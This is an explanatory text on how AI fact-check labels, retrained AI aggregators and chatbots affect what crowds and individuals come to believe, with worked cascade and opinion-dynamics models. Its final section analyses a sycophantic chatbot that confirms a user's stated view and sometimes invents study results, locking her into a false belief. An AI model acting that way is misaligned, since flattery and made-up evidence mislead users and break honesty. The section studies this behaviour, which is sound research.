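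Something similar already happens on X, where people reply to posts by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether they are true. Grok answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and the rival chatbot Perplexity between February and September 2025. In the paper's own sample from early 2026, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post on which X displayed a note from its crowdsourced fact-checkers. Unlike a label shown to everyone, many of Grok's answers reach only a small audience. Their accuracy is also hard to establish. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

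### When the first reader follows the label

Suppose a post claims that a town's tap water is unsafe, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Readers take turns marking it "true" or "false", and later readers can see those marks. Each reader has a private impression that is right with probability q = 0.7, so it provides 1.22 bits of evidence, the same as a grower's trial. Everyone also sees the same AI verdict, which is right with probability a. The readers know both accuracies and reason correctly.

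If a = 0.85, the AI's label is worth log₂(0.85/0.15), or 2.50 bits. The AI labels the post false, but Nadia, the first reader, has the impression that it is true. Her impression offsets 1.22 of the label's 2.50 bits, which leaves 1.28 bits in favour of "false", so she marks it false. She would have done the same if her impression had agreed with the label. Later readers therefore can't infer her impression from her mark, so Oskar, the second reader, and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

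This happens whenever the label is worth at least as much as one private impression:

log(a / (1 − a)) ≥ log(q / (1 − q)), or simply a ≥ q

Lu and colleagues call this condition the Gateway. When it holds, the crowd is right exactly when the AI is right, however many people read the post. (If a and q are exactly equal, the result also requires that undecided readers side with the label.)

The condition changes if readers don't start at even odds. If 62% of such posts are true, a verdict of "true" starts a cascade once the AI is 59% accurate, but a verdict of "false" starts one only at 79%. Even odds may be about right for posts that people question, since Grok called 51.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true when it gave a clear verdict.

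A label could also show a score instead of a verdict. With q = 0.7, a cascade would then start immediately only on posts where the AI's score justified at least 70% confidence one way or the other. Readers' own impressions would still count on the other posts.

### When the label only tips the balance

Now suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time, so its verdict of "false" provides 0.58 bits of evidence. Nadia's impression outweighs it, so she marks the post according to her own view.

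If Nadia marks the post false, as the label does, the public evidence for "false" rises to 1.81 bits. One impression can't overturn that, so everyone after her marks the post false too. If she marks it true, the evidence favours "true" by 0.64 bits, and Oskar still follows his own impression. If he then marks it false, the balance returns to what it was before Nadia's judgement. If he marks it true, the evidence for "true" reaches 1.86 bits, and everyone after him marks the post true despite the label.

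Let m be the probability that a private impression agrees with the label, and u the probability that the crowd ends up agreeing with it. Either the first reader agrees, or the first disagrees and the second agrees, which puts the crowd back at the start:

u = m + (1 − m) × m × u, so u = m / (1 − m(1 − m))

When the label is right, m is 0.7 and the crowd reaches the right answer with probability 0.7/0.79, or 0.886. When the label is wrong, m is 0.3, so the crowd follows it with probability 0.3/0.79, or 0.380, and reaches the right answer with probability 0.620.

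This calculation does not depend on the AI's accuracy. Higher accuracy only makes the label more likely to be correct. Once the label is given, one from an AI that is right 51% of the time is as hard to overrule as one from an AI that is right 69% of the time.

Even here, a cascade soon stops readers' impressions from entering the record. It starts after an average of 1.6 recorded impressions if the label is right, and 2.2 if it is wrong.

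### A better label can make the crowd worse

With a strong label, the crowd ends up right if and only if the AI is right. With a weak label, the crowd is less likely to end up right when the AI is right, but it has a 62% chance of recovering when the AI is wrong. The table shows how often the crowd ends up right in each case, with q = 0.7.

| How often the AI is right | Crowd accuracy if readers treat the label as weak evidence | Crowd accuracy if readers follow the label |
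|---|---|---|
| 55% | 76.6% | 55% |
| 69% | 80.4% | 69% |
| 75% | 82.0% | 75% |
| 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 95% |

Readers who know how accurate the AI is will start following it once it is right 70% of the time, but the crowd doesn't benefit until it is right 84.5% of the time. Improving the AI from 69% to 71% lowers the crowd's accuracy from about 80% to 71%, even though nobody is making a mistake. If the label is 75% accurate, Nadia is right more often when she follows it than when she trusts her own impression, but then the people after her can't learn from her impression. The potato village did worse with a slightly better-informed first grower for the same reason, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call "the principle of countervailing adjustment".

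The 84.5% figure is the accuracy at which a label is worth exactly two impressions. A crowd overrules a weak label when the impressions against it outnumber those for it by two, so at this accuracy the evidence is evenly balanced and overruling the label does no good or harm on average. The crowd is usually right to overrule a less accurate AI and usually wrong to overrule a more accurate one.

The potato village, which had no label, also settled on the right variety 84.5% of the time, because its cascades required a lead of two trials. A label that everyone follows therefore has to be more than 84.5% accurate to improve on having no label. But this threshold depends on how ties are broken. Under the tie rule Lu and colleagues use, a crowd without a label is only 70% accurate, so even a poor label helps if readers know how poor it is.

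The threshold rises if letting a wrong label stand does more harm than overruling a right one. If it does five times as much harm, the AI should lead only if it is right at least about 96% of the time.

Readers' behavior depends on how accurate they believe the AI is. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, when the label was right 55% of the time and readers treated it as weak evidence, the crowd was right about 77% of the time. Once readers believed the label was more than 70% accurate, the crowd's accuracy fell to 55%. Too little trust does less harm. Even if the AI is never wrong, a crowd that treats its label as weak evidence loses only 11 percentage points of accuracy.

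### How much a unanimous crowd proves

Suppose 100 readers have all marked the tap-water post false after seeing the 85% label. A visitor who counts their marks the way the naive growers counted plantings would find 122 bits of evidence against the post. The correct figure is 2.50 bits, all from the AI, and the gap grows without limit as more readers mark the post false.

The village's choice rested on two real trials, but a crowd following an AI label may have no human evidence behind its verdict. Even a visitor who understands cascades will be too confident in that verdict if nobody mentions the label. The visitor would assume that the unanimous crowd relied on two private impressions and would be 84.5% sure it was right. If readers were following an overrated label that is right 55% of the time, the visitor should be only 55% sure.

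A strong label also makes a cascade much less fragile than an ordinary one. Readers will use their own impressions again only if contrary public evidence brings the odds close enough to even for a single impression to tip them. Against the 85% label, a fact-check that readers know to be more than 71% accurate would be enough, but if they believed the label was 95% accurate, the fact-check would have to be more than 89% accurate. As in the village, the number of people who have already followed makes no difference. If the platform withdrew the label, and readers knew that everyone before them had only followed it, the next reader would start from even odds, as if nobody had judged the post.

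Adding a label late creates a different problem for visitors. In another of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a strong label redirected everyone who came after it, even if a cascade was already under way. But if it appeared after more than half the readers had judged, the majority in the running total still reflected the old cascade, although every new reader went the other way. The redirection also depends on the tie rule, which in these simulations lets the old cascade rest on a single impression. If it rested on two, an 85% label against it would roughly cancel them, and readers would go back to judging for themselves.

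### How much weight people give an AI verdict

To find out which side of the condition real people are on, Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022). In it, 538 American crowdworkers each judged ten COVID-19 stories from a set of 20 true and 20 false ones. For each story, participants gave an initial judgment, saw the final judgments of those before them, and then gave their own final judgment. This produced 480 sequences, most of them 11 judgments long. Participants saw no AI verdict in a third of the sequences, saw one before their initial judgment in another third, and saw one after it in the rest. The researchers had tuned the AI to be right about 75% of the stories.

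A pilot study put people's unaided accuracy at about 51.5%, barely better than guessing. One AI verdict was therefore worth about 18 private impressions. Perfectly rational participants who knew this would all have followed the AI, but the first person in a sequence sided with it about 65% of the time. Everyone sided with it in only 4% of sequences when its verdict came first, and in 12% when it came after the initial judgment.

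The AI still had a large effect. When it was wrong, the majority was right in only about a third of sequences, compared with roughly 54% when there was no AI. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the AI's influence was about the same however many people had judged the story, so the crowd neither magnified nor corrected its errors.

The reanalysis estimated from people's choices that, on the log-odds scale, the average participant gave the AI's verdict 0.49 times the weight of their own initial judgment (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). A ratio of 1 would be enough to make the first person follow the AI regardless of their own judgment, so at the average ratio private impressions still influence the recorded choices. The estimate uses only sequences in which participants made their initial judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, because the verdict could otherwise have influenced that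 judgment.

Participants varied widely around this average. About 46% gave the AI roughly 0.3 times the weight of their own view. Another 20% gave it about 1.8 times the weight, enough to follow it whatever their own view. The analysis couldn't clearly classify the remaining third. A reader who can't tell which earlier judgments came from people following the AI has the same problem as Bohren's growers, who had to guess how many of their neighbours were copying.

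One AI verdict also carried the same weight as 3.5 other people's judgments when participants saw it after their initial judgment, and 6.1 when they saw it before. Lu and colleagues conclude that an AI verdict influences people more if they see it first. But seeing the AI first may mainly have made people pay less attention to one another. The estimated weight on the AI was nearly the same in both groups (0.47 and 0.42), while the weight on other people's judgments was 1.41 when the AI came first and 2.18 when it came later. The comparison is uncertain either way, because the method can't separate the weight people give to evidence from how erratically they choose. The original analysis found no clear effect of timing on accuracy.

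The ratio of 0.49 may also be too low for everyday use. Participants had just recorded an opinion and people like to be consistent, whereas somebody scrolling past a labelled post hasn't recorded one. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes research in which people gave their own information too much weight only when it conflicted with what others had done, which is the situation that decides whether a cascade starts.

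Another finding casts doubt on the model's assumption that private impressions are independent. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on one story to 100% on another, and about a third of sequences went against the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Some stories evidently struck most people as true, or as false, for the same reasons. Readers who share a misconception can't correct one another, so the 62% recovery rate is probably too high for real crowds whose impressions are equally accurate on average.

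Other experiments have found both higher and lower trust in AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. They gave the recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65 if it came from a company's AI system, and 0.55 if it came from a personal AI or a human expert. If the rest of the weight stayed on their own first forecasts, they gave more weight to either AI's recommendation than to those forecasts. The estimates are imprecise. The interval for the personal AI's weight is 0.36 to 0.70, and a different measure put that weight at 0.41.

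Bennouna found that workers gave an AI about a quarter of the correct weight, but this doesn't show whether they would follow it over their own judgment, because it compares their trust in the AI with the ideal, not with their trust in themselves. Someone whose own impression is nearly worthless can badly undervalue an AI and still follow it every time. The experiment was also poorly suited to showing whether workers allowed for evidence they shared with the AI, because they shared little.

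Some evidence suggests that people allow for the AI's influence on others. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed participants health headlines along with the judgments of earlier participants, one supposed expert and, in some groups, an AI. The AI influenced people more than the expert did. When most of the earlier participants agreed with the AI, people gave those participants' opinions slightly less weight. Discounting opinions that share a source is the right kind of correction, but a slight discount would not stop a visitor's confidence from growing with the size of the crowd.

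### Calling in an expert

A platform can't avoid the trade-off by making its label stronger or weaker, so Lu and colleagues simulated two changes to what the crowd learns from.

One of them uses delay as a warning. When a label is weak, the crowd takes slightly longer to settle if the label is wrong. The first reader whose own impression no longer matters is, on average, number 3.2 in line if the label is wrong and number 2.6 if it is right. If no cascade has formed by a certain point, the platform could send the post to an expert, whom the simulation assumes to be infallible. In the best simulated case, the crowd then ended up right on almost every post that the AI had judged correctly and on about 70% of the others.

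Working through the model with q = 0.7 shows that this rule amounts to calling the expert whenever the first reader contradicts the label, which gives exactly those results. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the platform sends 46% of all posts to an expert. Waiting longer doesn't make the warning more reliable. If there is still no cascade after two judgments, the first reader disagreed with the label and the second agreed, which is equally likely (21%) whether the label is right or wrong.

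The rule also fails where the danger is greatest, because readers who follow a label outright never contradict it, so the platform doesn't call the expert. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd in which 40% of readers gave the AI too much weight and 60% gave it too little. With an 85% label, the platform called the expert on only 13% of posts, and the crowd recovered from 31% of the AI's errors.

### Giving readers different labels

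The other change is to give each reader a separate AI verdict whose errors are independent of everyone else's. A reader who follows such a verdict adds evidence to the record that later readers don't already have. A cascade still forms eventually, but on better information. By the formula for the potato village, a cascade built on independent signals that are each right 85% of the time is wrong 3% of the time, compared with 15% for a crowd that follows a single label of the same accuracy.

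In the simulations with the mixed crowd, separate verdicts raised accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when it was right 60% of the time. The crowd never did worse with them than with no AI. These results depend on the AIs making independent mistakes, which real AIs don't do, so they don't show that separate verdicts are a much better remedy in practice.

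Asking the same model again for each reader adds little independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of language models on yes-or-no forecasting questions. Ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy alone.

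Using models from different companies may not help much either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This remedy could therefore become less effective as AI improves. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to true-or-false labels, because two wrong verdicts on the same post always match. The relevant measure for those labels is how often two AIs are wrong about the same posts.

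*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and unpredictable events push all the errors the same way. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

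The correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model in the prediction-market study doesn't have this problem, since it compares which questions each copy got wrong. At that correlation, two labels that are each right 85% of the time would both be wrong on 11% of posts, compared with about 2% if their errors were independent. A second label from the same model would therefore mislead the crowd again on most of the posts where a single shared label had misled it.

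## An AI trained on the opinions it shapes: the speed of updating

The AI label on the tap-water post stayed the same whatever readers said about it. But if a developer keeps retraining a chatbot on users' conversations, the chatbot's answers follow its users' opinions, which partly come from its earlier answers. Acemoglu and colleagues ask how quickly such an AI should update.

The pilots and their assistant formed the same kind of loop, but in this model trust weights sum to one, so repeated opinions can't keep gaining weight. People also get all their evidence at the start. Everyone therefore ends up agreeing, which leaves the question of what they agree on.

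### The model

Suppose 200 anglers and 100 rowers want to know how many otters live along a river. Each person starts with an estimate from their own sightings, then follows DeGroot's rule, repeatedly averaging the opinions of the people they listen to. From the second round, they also consult an AI aggregator, which keeps updating on their current opinions.

The training weights α say how much each person's opinion counts in the AI's training data. They sum to one, but may be uneven because some people write more than others or because the developer adjusts the data. Reliance β is the share of a person's new opinion that comes from the AI. Retention ρ is the share of its last output that the AI keeps at each update, so a high ρ means slow updating. In each round:

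the AI's new output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × the average of people's opinions, weighted by α

a person's new opinion = (1 − β) × the average of the people they listen to + β × the AI's last output

The AI's first output is the α-weighted average of the original estimates. Since everyone's estimate is equally reliable, the best available answer is their plain average. The learning gap is the distance between this plain average and the final consensus.

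### The anglers and the rowers

Each person is five times as likely to listen to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. This ratio, called homophily, measures how segregated the groups are. Anglers give 10/11 of their attention to anglers and 1/11 to rowers, while rowers give 5/7 to rowers and 2/7 to anglers.

The anglers' first estimates average 60 otters and the rowers' average 30. Anglers make up two-thirds of the population, so the plain average is 50. Without an AI, each group's influence is proportional to the attention it gets from the other group. The anglers get 2/7 and the rowers get 1/11, a ratio of 22 to 7. The anglers' share of the influence is therefore 22/29, or 0.759, and the consensus is 52.8.

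The example now includes the AI. Everyone's reliance is 0.2, retention is 0.5, and the anglers get 90% of the training weight, perhaps because they post far more. The AI's first output is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57.

| Round | Anglers' average | Rowers' average | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 60.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 1 | 57.3 | 38.6 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 46.5 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 55.6 |
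| eventually | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

The anglers' influence has risen to 0.824, and the learning gap has grown from 2.8 to 4.7 otters. Anglers already had too much influence, and the AI now passes their opinions on to rowers who would otherwise have heard less of them.

### What determines the consensus

For any network, the consensus is

(αp + zWp) / (1 + the sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)W)⁻¹

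Here p is the list of starting estimates, W is the trust matrix for the people alone, and B is a matrix whose diagonal entries are each person's reliance, with zeros elsewhere.

The first term, αp, is the AI's first output. Wp is the list of people's opinions after their first round of talking, before the AI's output reaches them. Each entry of z is the weight of one of these opinions, where the AI's first output has a weight of 1. The division makes the weights sum to 1.

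The inverse matrix in z adds up all the routes by which opinions pass from person to person before entering the training data. Each step multiplies a route's weight by 1 − β, the share of an opinion that comes from other people. The factor 1 − ρ is the share of the AI's output that it replaces each round. Higher reliance (β) and higher retention (ρ) therefore both make z smaller, which gives the AI's first output more weight.

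In the otter example, the entries of z sum to (1 − ρ)/β = 2.5, of which the anglers together have 2.038 and the rowers 0.462. The consensus is

(57 + 2.038 × 57.27 + 0.462 × 38.57) / 3.5 = 54.7

The AI's first output has 29% of the total weight. With a retention of 0.9, it would have 67%.

If both groups rely on the AI equally, the anglers' final influence always lies between their influence without the AI (0.759 in the example) and their share of the training weight (0.9). In the example, it is 46% of the way from the first to the second. Slower updating moves it closer to the training share, which can be nearer to the ideal or further from it. The table shows the anglers' influence at three updating speeds. The ideal is 0.667.

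| Anglers' share of training weight | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | ρ = 0.5 | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| 67% | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.690 |
| 50% | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.565 |

When anglers get 90% of the weight, an AI that updates slowly does more damage than one that updates quickly. When they get 50%, a fast AI almost eliminates the learning gap, while a slow one overcorrects so much that people would be better off with no AI.

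### The speed theorem

The main theorem is about developers who don't know exactly who listens to whom, or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a developer could choose training weights that improve on having no AI across a whole range of these possibilities.

They fix the ratio of the two groups' sizes at some value π above 1. Homophily can be anywhere in a given finite range whose lower end is above 2π and whose upper end is above 20π. Each group's reliance can be anything between 0 and 1, and the two need not be equal. The theorem says that there is then a critical retention ρ* between 0 and 1:

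- If ρ is below ρ*, the set of training weights that reduce the learning gap in every one of these cases has measure zero. A weight picked at random would have no chance of being in it.
- If ρ is above ρ*, the set has positive measure, so there is some range of weights that works in every case.

The proof shows that ρ* is at least 1/2, but it can be much higher. For groups in a ratio of 2 to 1 and homophily between 5 and 41, the paper's formulas give a ρ* of about 0.98. An AI with that retention takes about 34 rounds to move halfway to a new opinion, or eight months if people compare opinions once a week. At a retention of 0.99, any training share for the anglers between 58% and 69% would work.

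Fast updating fails this test because different patterns of use require opposite corrections. Suppose homophily is 41 and retention is 0.5. If only the rowers use the AI, it brings them anglers' opinions that they would otherwise rarely hear. To avoid adding to the anglers' influence, the developer has to keep the anglers' training share below about 13%. If instead the anglers rely on the AI almost completely and the rowers hardly use it, the rowers gain far too much influence through the AI unless the anglers' share is above about 89%, so no share can meet both conditions.

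A slow AI avoids this conflict because its first output, calculated from the original estimates, mostly determines the result, regardless of who uses it later. When anglers receive two-thirds of the training weight, that output equals the plain average.

A fast AI may help in most of the cases and still fail the theorem's test because of one. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the developer knows the network and how much each group relies on the AI, some range of weights helps at any speed. In the otter example, giving the anglers any share between about 36% and 76% reduces the gap, and 56% removes it. The best share is below two-thirds because the AI has to offset the anglers' extra influence in conversation.

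Unequal reliance also matters at least as much as speed. A developer might know that both groups rely on the AI equally, but not how much, and know only that homophily is above 1. Giving the anglers two-thirds of the training weight would then reduce the gap at every speed, because their influence would end up between two-thirds and the higher level it would have reached without the AI. A developer who can't slow its model down could therefore still do well by finding out who uses it.

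Acemoglu and colleagues compare the failure of fast updating to model collapse, in which AI models deteriorate after repeated training on AI-generated data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough fresh human data can prevent this, although a small fixed proportion may not be enough. But in the otter example, all the training data after the first round is already human opinions. More opinions wouldn't help unless they came from people who had seen more otters or hadn't used the AI.

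### Whose opinions the AI learns from

If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority gets more than π²/(π² + 1) of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus worse, and the learning gap with the AI grows as the groups become more segregated. When the size ratio π is 2, the cut-off is 80%. This is also the most influence the anglers can have without an AI, however rarely the groups talk. With 90% of the training weight on anglers, the learning gap is 2 otters with no homophily, 4.7 when homophily is 5 and 6.1 when it is 20.

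Giving the minority more than half the training weight can correct this, but only at intermediate levels of segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for cases where people rely little enough on the AI. In the otter example, giving the rowers 60% helps if homophily is between about 2.5 and 10. Below that range, the anglers have little excess influence to correct. Above it, the groups talk so little that the AI becomes the main link between them, and each group's influence on the consensus moves towards its training weight, which is too high for the rowers.

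Simulations with language models give some support to the idea that an AI's effect depends on the people around it. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a neutral model changed opinions considerably more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups. This is probably because like-minded people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

### One AI or several

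Now suppose anglers have first-hand evidence only about otters, and rowers only about sandbanks. Everyone starts with an estimate of zero on the other group's subject. The best answer on each subject is the average estimate of the group that has evidence.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single AI, which uses the same training weights for both subjects, with two local aggregators. One learns about otters only from the anglers, and the other about sandbanks only from the rowers. Each group relies more on the aggregator for its own subject.

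The table shows the percentage by which the consensus falls below the best answer. Homophily is 5 and retention is 0.5. Each group's reliance on the shared AI is 0.2. With local aggregators, each group's reliance is 0.2 on the aggregator for its own subject and 0.1 on the other.

| Subject | No AI | One shared AI, 90% of weight on anglers | Two local aggregators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otters | 24% | 18% | 14% |
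| Sandbanks | 76% | 82% | 49% |

The local aggregators beat having no AI on both subjects, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds at any speed of updating. They also prove that replacing local aggregators with a shared AI makes learning worse on at least one subject. The shared AI uses the same training weights for both subjects, so if the anglers gain influence on otters, they gain the same influence on sandbanks, about which they know nothing. Its errors on the two subjects therefore always sum to 100%, while the local aggregators' errors sum to less.

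This is a weaker argument for separate AI systems than it may seem. The shared AI does worse because it can't give anglers more weight on otters and rowers more weight on sandbanks. A single language model might well learn to do that, which would make it equivalent to two local aggregators in this model.

The large errors also depend on treating ignorance as a sincere estimate of zero. If rowers who knew nothing about otters adopted the anglers' view, the consensus on otters would be right even without an AI.

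### Do people average opinions?

The evidence for naive averaging is mixed. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico. They fitted a model in which some people are Bayesian and the rest average naively, and estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian.

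People also seem to move towards an AI's advice roughly as the model assumes, at least on average. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise. When those who had put the probability at 10% or less saw the verdict "more likely over 21", their average rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points. Both groups moved a little under half the way to 62%, the level above which people stopped reacting to this verdict. A constant reliance on the AI would produce the same pattern, while Bayes' rule would usually make people who are already nearly certain move less.

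Individuals were much less regular. They left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time, and 8.5% of participants never changed any. Averaging implies that people who are surer than an AI become less sure after hearing its estimate, but the experiment can't test this because the AI gave a verdict instead of a number.

### When the AI arrives, and who shares a mistake

The benefit of slow updating depends on the AI seeing people's original estimates before they have discussed them. Suppose the developer launches the AI after the anglers and rowers have talked for ten rounds. Their averages are then only about a quarter of an otter apart, and the consensus has to end up between them. No choice of speed or training weights could recover the lost information. The model therefore describes a new question better than one that people have argued about for years.

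The reason the groups disagree also matters. If everyone's errors are independent, as the model assumes, the averages of 200 anglers and 100 rowers would usually be close together, and it would hardly matter which group had more influence. The AI with 90% of its training weight on anglers would raise the typical error of the consensus to only about 5% above the best possible, compared with 2% without an AI.

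The distortion becomes serious if people in the same group share a mistake, for instance because the anglers all keep counting the same family of otters. The plain average is then no longer the best answer. If the two groups' shared mistakes are equally large on average and individual errors are negligible, each group should have half the influence, so the anglers' 0.824 is even further from the ideal.

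### If people keep getting evidence

The learning gap is permanent only because nobody looks for otters after the first day. Oukaci and colleagues found that people who average opinions can still learn the truth if they keep getting new signals. They don't need to know who listens to whom, according to *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (2020).

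An AI that only averages opinions would be one more member of such a network, with no signals of its own. Its updating speed should then affect how quickly people learn but not what they eventually believe. In the pilots' case, by contrast, high mutual trust kept the estimates wrong despite endless new readings.

But new evidence may become scarcer if good AI advice discourages people from gathering it. The Stone Center cites declining human activity on Wikipedia as a possible sign that generative AI is already making shared knowledge harder to build.

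### If the AI has opinions of its own

The aggregator has only the information people give it, but real language models already have knowledge and biases before people use them. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), connected AI agents usually reached a consensus, as DeGroot's rule predicts. But their starting opinions had little effect on what that consensus was, which seemed to depend more on the subject and the model's biases.

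Even a small fixed opinion would completely change the result of the aggregator model. Suppose that, whenever the AI updates, 1% of the new material comes from an opinion it acquired in its original training and never revises. Everyone else's opinion keeps changing, so the fixed one slowly pulls them all towards it. With the reliance and retention of the otter example, people would get halfway there in almost 500 rounds. They would eventually adopt the AI's fixed opinion, and their original sightings would have no influence. This would be an advantage if that opinion came from a careful otter survey, but the same thing would happen if it were wrong.

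*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a related case, in which a biased AI rewrites the messages people send one another. The AI never learns from its users, but the effect of its bias still grows as they exchange opinions. An AI's influence can therefore build up without retraining, and a developer who stopped retraining to break the loop could still leave a bias in place.

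## One user and a chatbot that agrees: lock-in without a crowd

A chatbot can lock a user into a false belief without learning from anyone, just by choosing replies that suit what she has just told it. Chandra and colleagues published a model of such a conversation in February 2026, with one user and one bot that nobody retrains. The model therefore lacks the population-wide feedback that froze the pilots' estimates.

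### The model

Lena wants to know whether magnesium tablets prevent her migraines. They don't, but she starts out 50% sure that they do. In each round she tells a chatbot whether she thinks they work. Her answer is random, with the probability set by her belief, so if she is 70% sure the tablets work, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says they don't. The bot then looks up two studies and tells her the result of one. Each study points to the right answer with probability 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2.

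The sycophancy rate s is the probability that the bot chooses its reply to confirm what Lena just said. Otherwise it is impartial and picks one of the two studies at random. Chandra and colleagues compare two kinds of bot. One may invent results, so it can always confirm her view. The other reports only real results, so it can confirm her view only if at least one of the two studies agrees with it.

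Lena assumes that the bot is always impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which moves their natural logarithm by 0.41 (0.58 bits). To be 99% sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net confirmations give about 86 to 1 and twelve give about 130 to 1, so she needs twelve.

If the bot really is impartial, Lena has only a (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the tablets work. Even then, later studies would lower her confidence again.

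### When a false belief sustains itself

Now suppose Lena is already almost certain that the tablets work, so she nearly always says so. A bot that may invent results confirms this every time it is sycophantic, and 40% of the time when it isn't. Its replies support the falsehood more often than not if

s + 0.4(1 − s) > 1/2, or s > 1/6

A truthful bot can't confirm her when both studies point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. It can the other 64% of the time, so the condition becomes

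0.64s + 0.4(1 − s) > 1/2, or s > 5/12

The two thresholds and the other figures in this subsection follow from the model's rules, but Chandra and colleagues don't state them in their paper.

Below the threshold, Lena eventually comes to believe the truth, however sure of the falsehood she has become. Above it, the outcome depends on how sure she already is. With s = 0.5 and a bot that invents results, replies tend to push her further into the falsehood once she is more than 60% sure of it, and tend to bring her back if she is less sure. With a truthful bot, this tipping point is 92%. While she is exactly undecided, a truthful bot does her no harm on average, because 60% of its replies still point to the truth whatever s is.

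The table shows how often a user who starts at even odds ends up permanently convinced of the falsehood if the conversation never ends.

| Sycophancy rate s | Bot may invent results | Bot reports only real results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Escape is unlikely if the bot invents results. At s = 0.5, a user who has just passed 99% confidence has about one chance in 2,500 of ever returning to even odds. With a truthful bot and the same s, her chance is almost one in two.

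Lena still updates on every reply as readily as she did at the start. Her belief is stuck because the bot's replies now depend on it. A friend could dislodge it with evidence from elsewhere, but the longer she chats, the more evidence the friend would need. Just after she passes 99%, it would take at least 11 independent studies to bring her down to the 60% tipping point. Another 100 rounds would add about 40 net confirmations, so by then it would take about 51 studies. If the developer made the bot impartial at that stage, she would recover, but returning to even odds would take about 260 more rounds.

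### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting and counted the users who at some point became 99% sure of the falsehood. When the bot could invent results and the user thought it was impartial, the share of such users rose with the bot's sycophancy, s, and reached one half at s = 1. At that level the bot agrees with everything the user says, so the truth has no influence, and her own early statements determine whether she moves toward the truth or the falsehood.

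Restricting the bot to real facts lowered the rate, but even at s = 0.1, well below 5/12, it was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot. In a longer conversation, all of those users would eventually have changed their minds.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic, without telling her how often. She begins by treating every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about s and the facts together. Warned users became falsely certain much less often at every value of s. When the bot could invent results, their rate of false certainty was still significantly above the baseline for s between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when s was 0.6 or higher, because users soon detect such frequent sycophancy.

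A truthful bot misled unwarned users less than one that could invent results. Oddly, when the two remedies were combined, the truthful bot misled warned users more than the other bot did.

Chandra and colleagues also paired warned users with a bot that made things up regardless of what the user thought, to check that agreement, and not just invention, was causing the false certainty. This bot generally caused less false certainty than the sycophantic one, except at rates of 0.8 or more, when real facts became so rare that users had little to check the inventions against.

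### Why a warning is not enough

A warned user correctly discounts the bot's agreement. Suppose Lena says the tablets work and the bot agrees. If she thinks s is 0.9, the reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.94 and gives her only 0.03 bits of evidence. If she thinks s is 0.1, the ratio is 0.64/0.46 and she gets 0.48 bits, close to the 0.58 she would get from an impartial source. When the bot can invent results, a contradiction always counts as much as one from an impartial source, because a bot that was trying to please her would never have contradicted her.

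This is why mild sycophancy is the greater danger to her. A bot with a low s contradicts her often, so she correctly concludes that it is mostly honest. She then gives its flattery almost as much weight as a real finding. If several of the first studies she hears about are also misleading, they and the flattery together can push her confidence past 99%.

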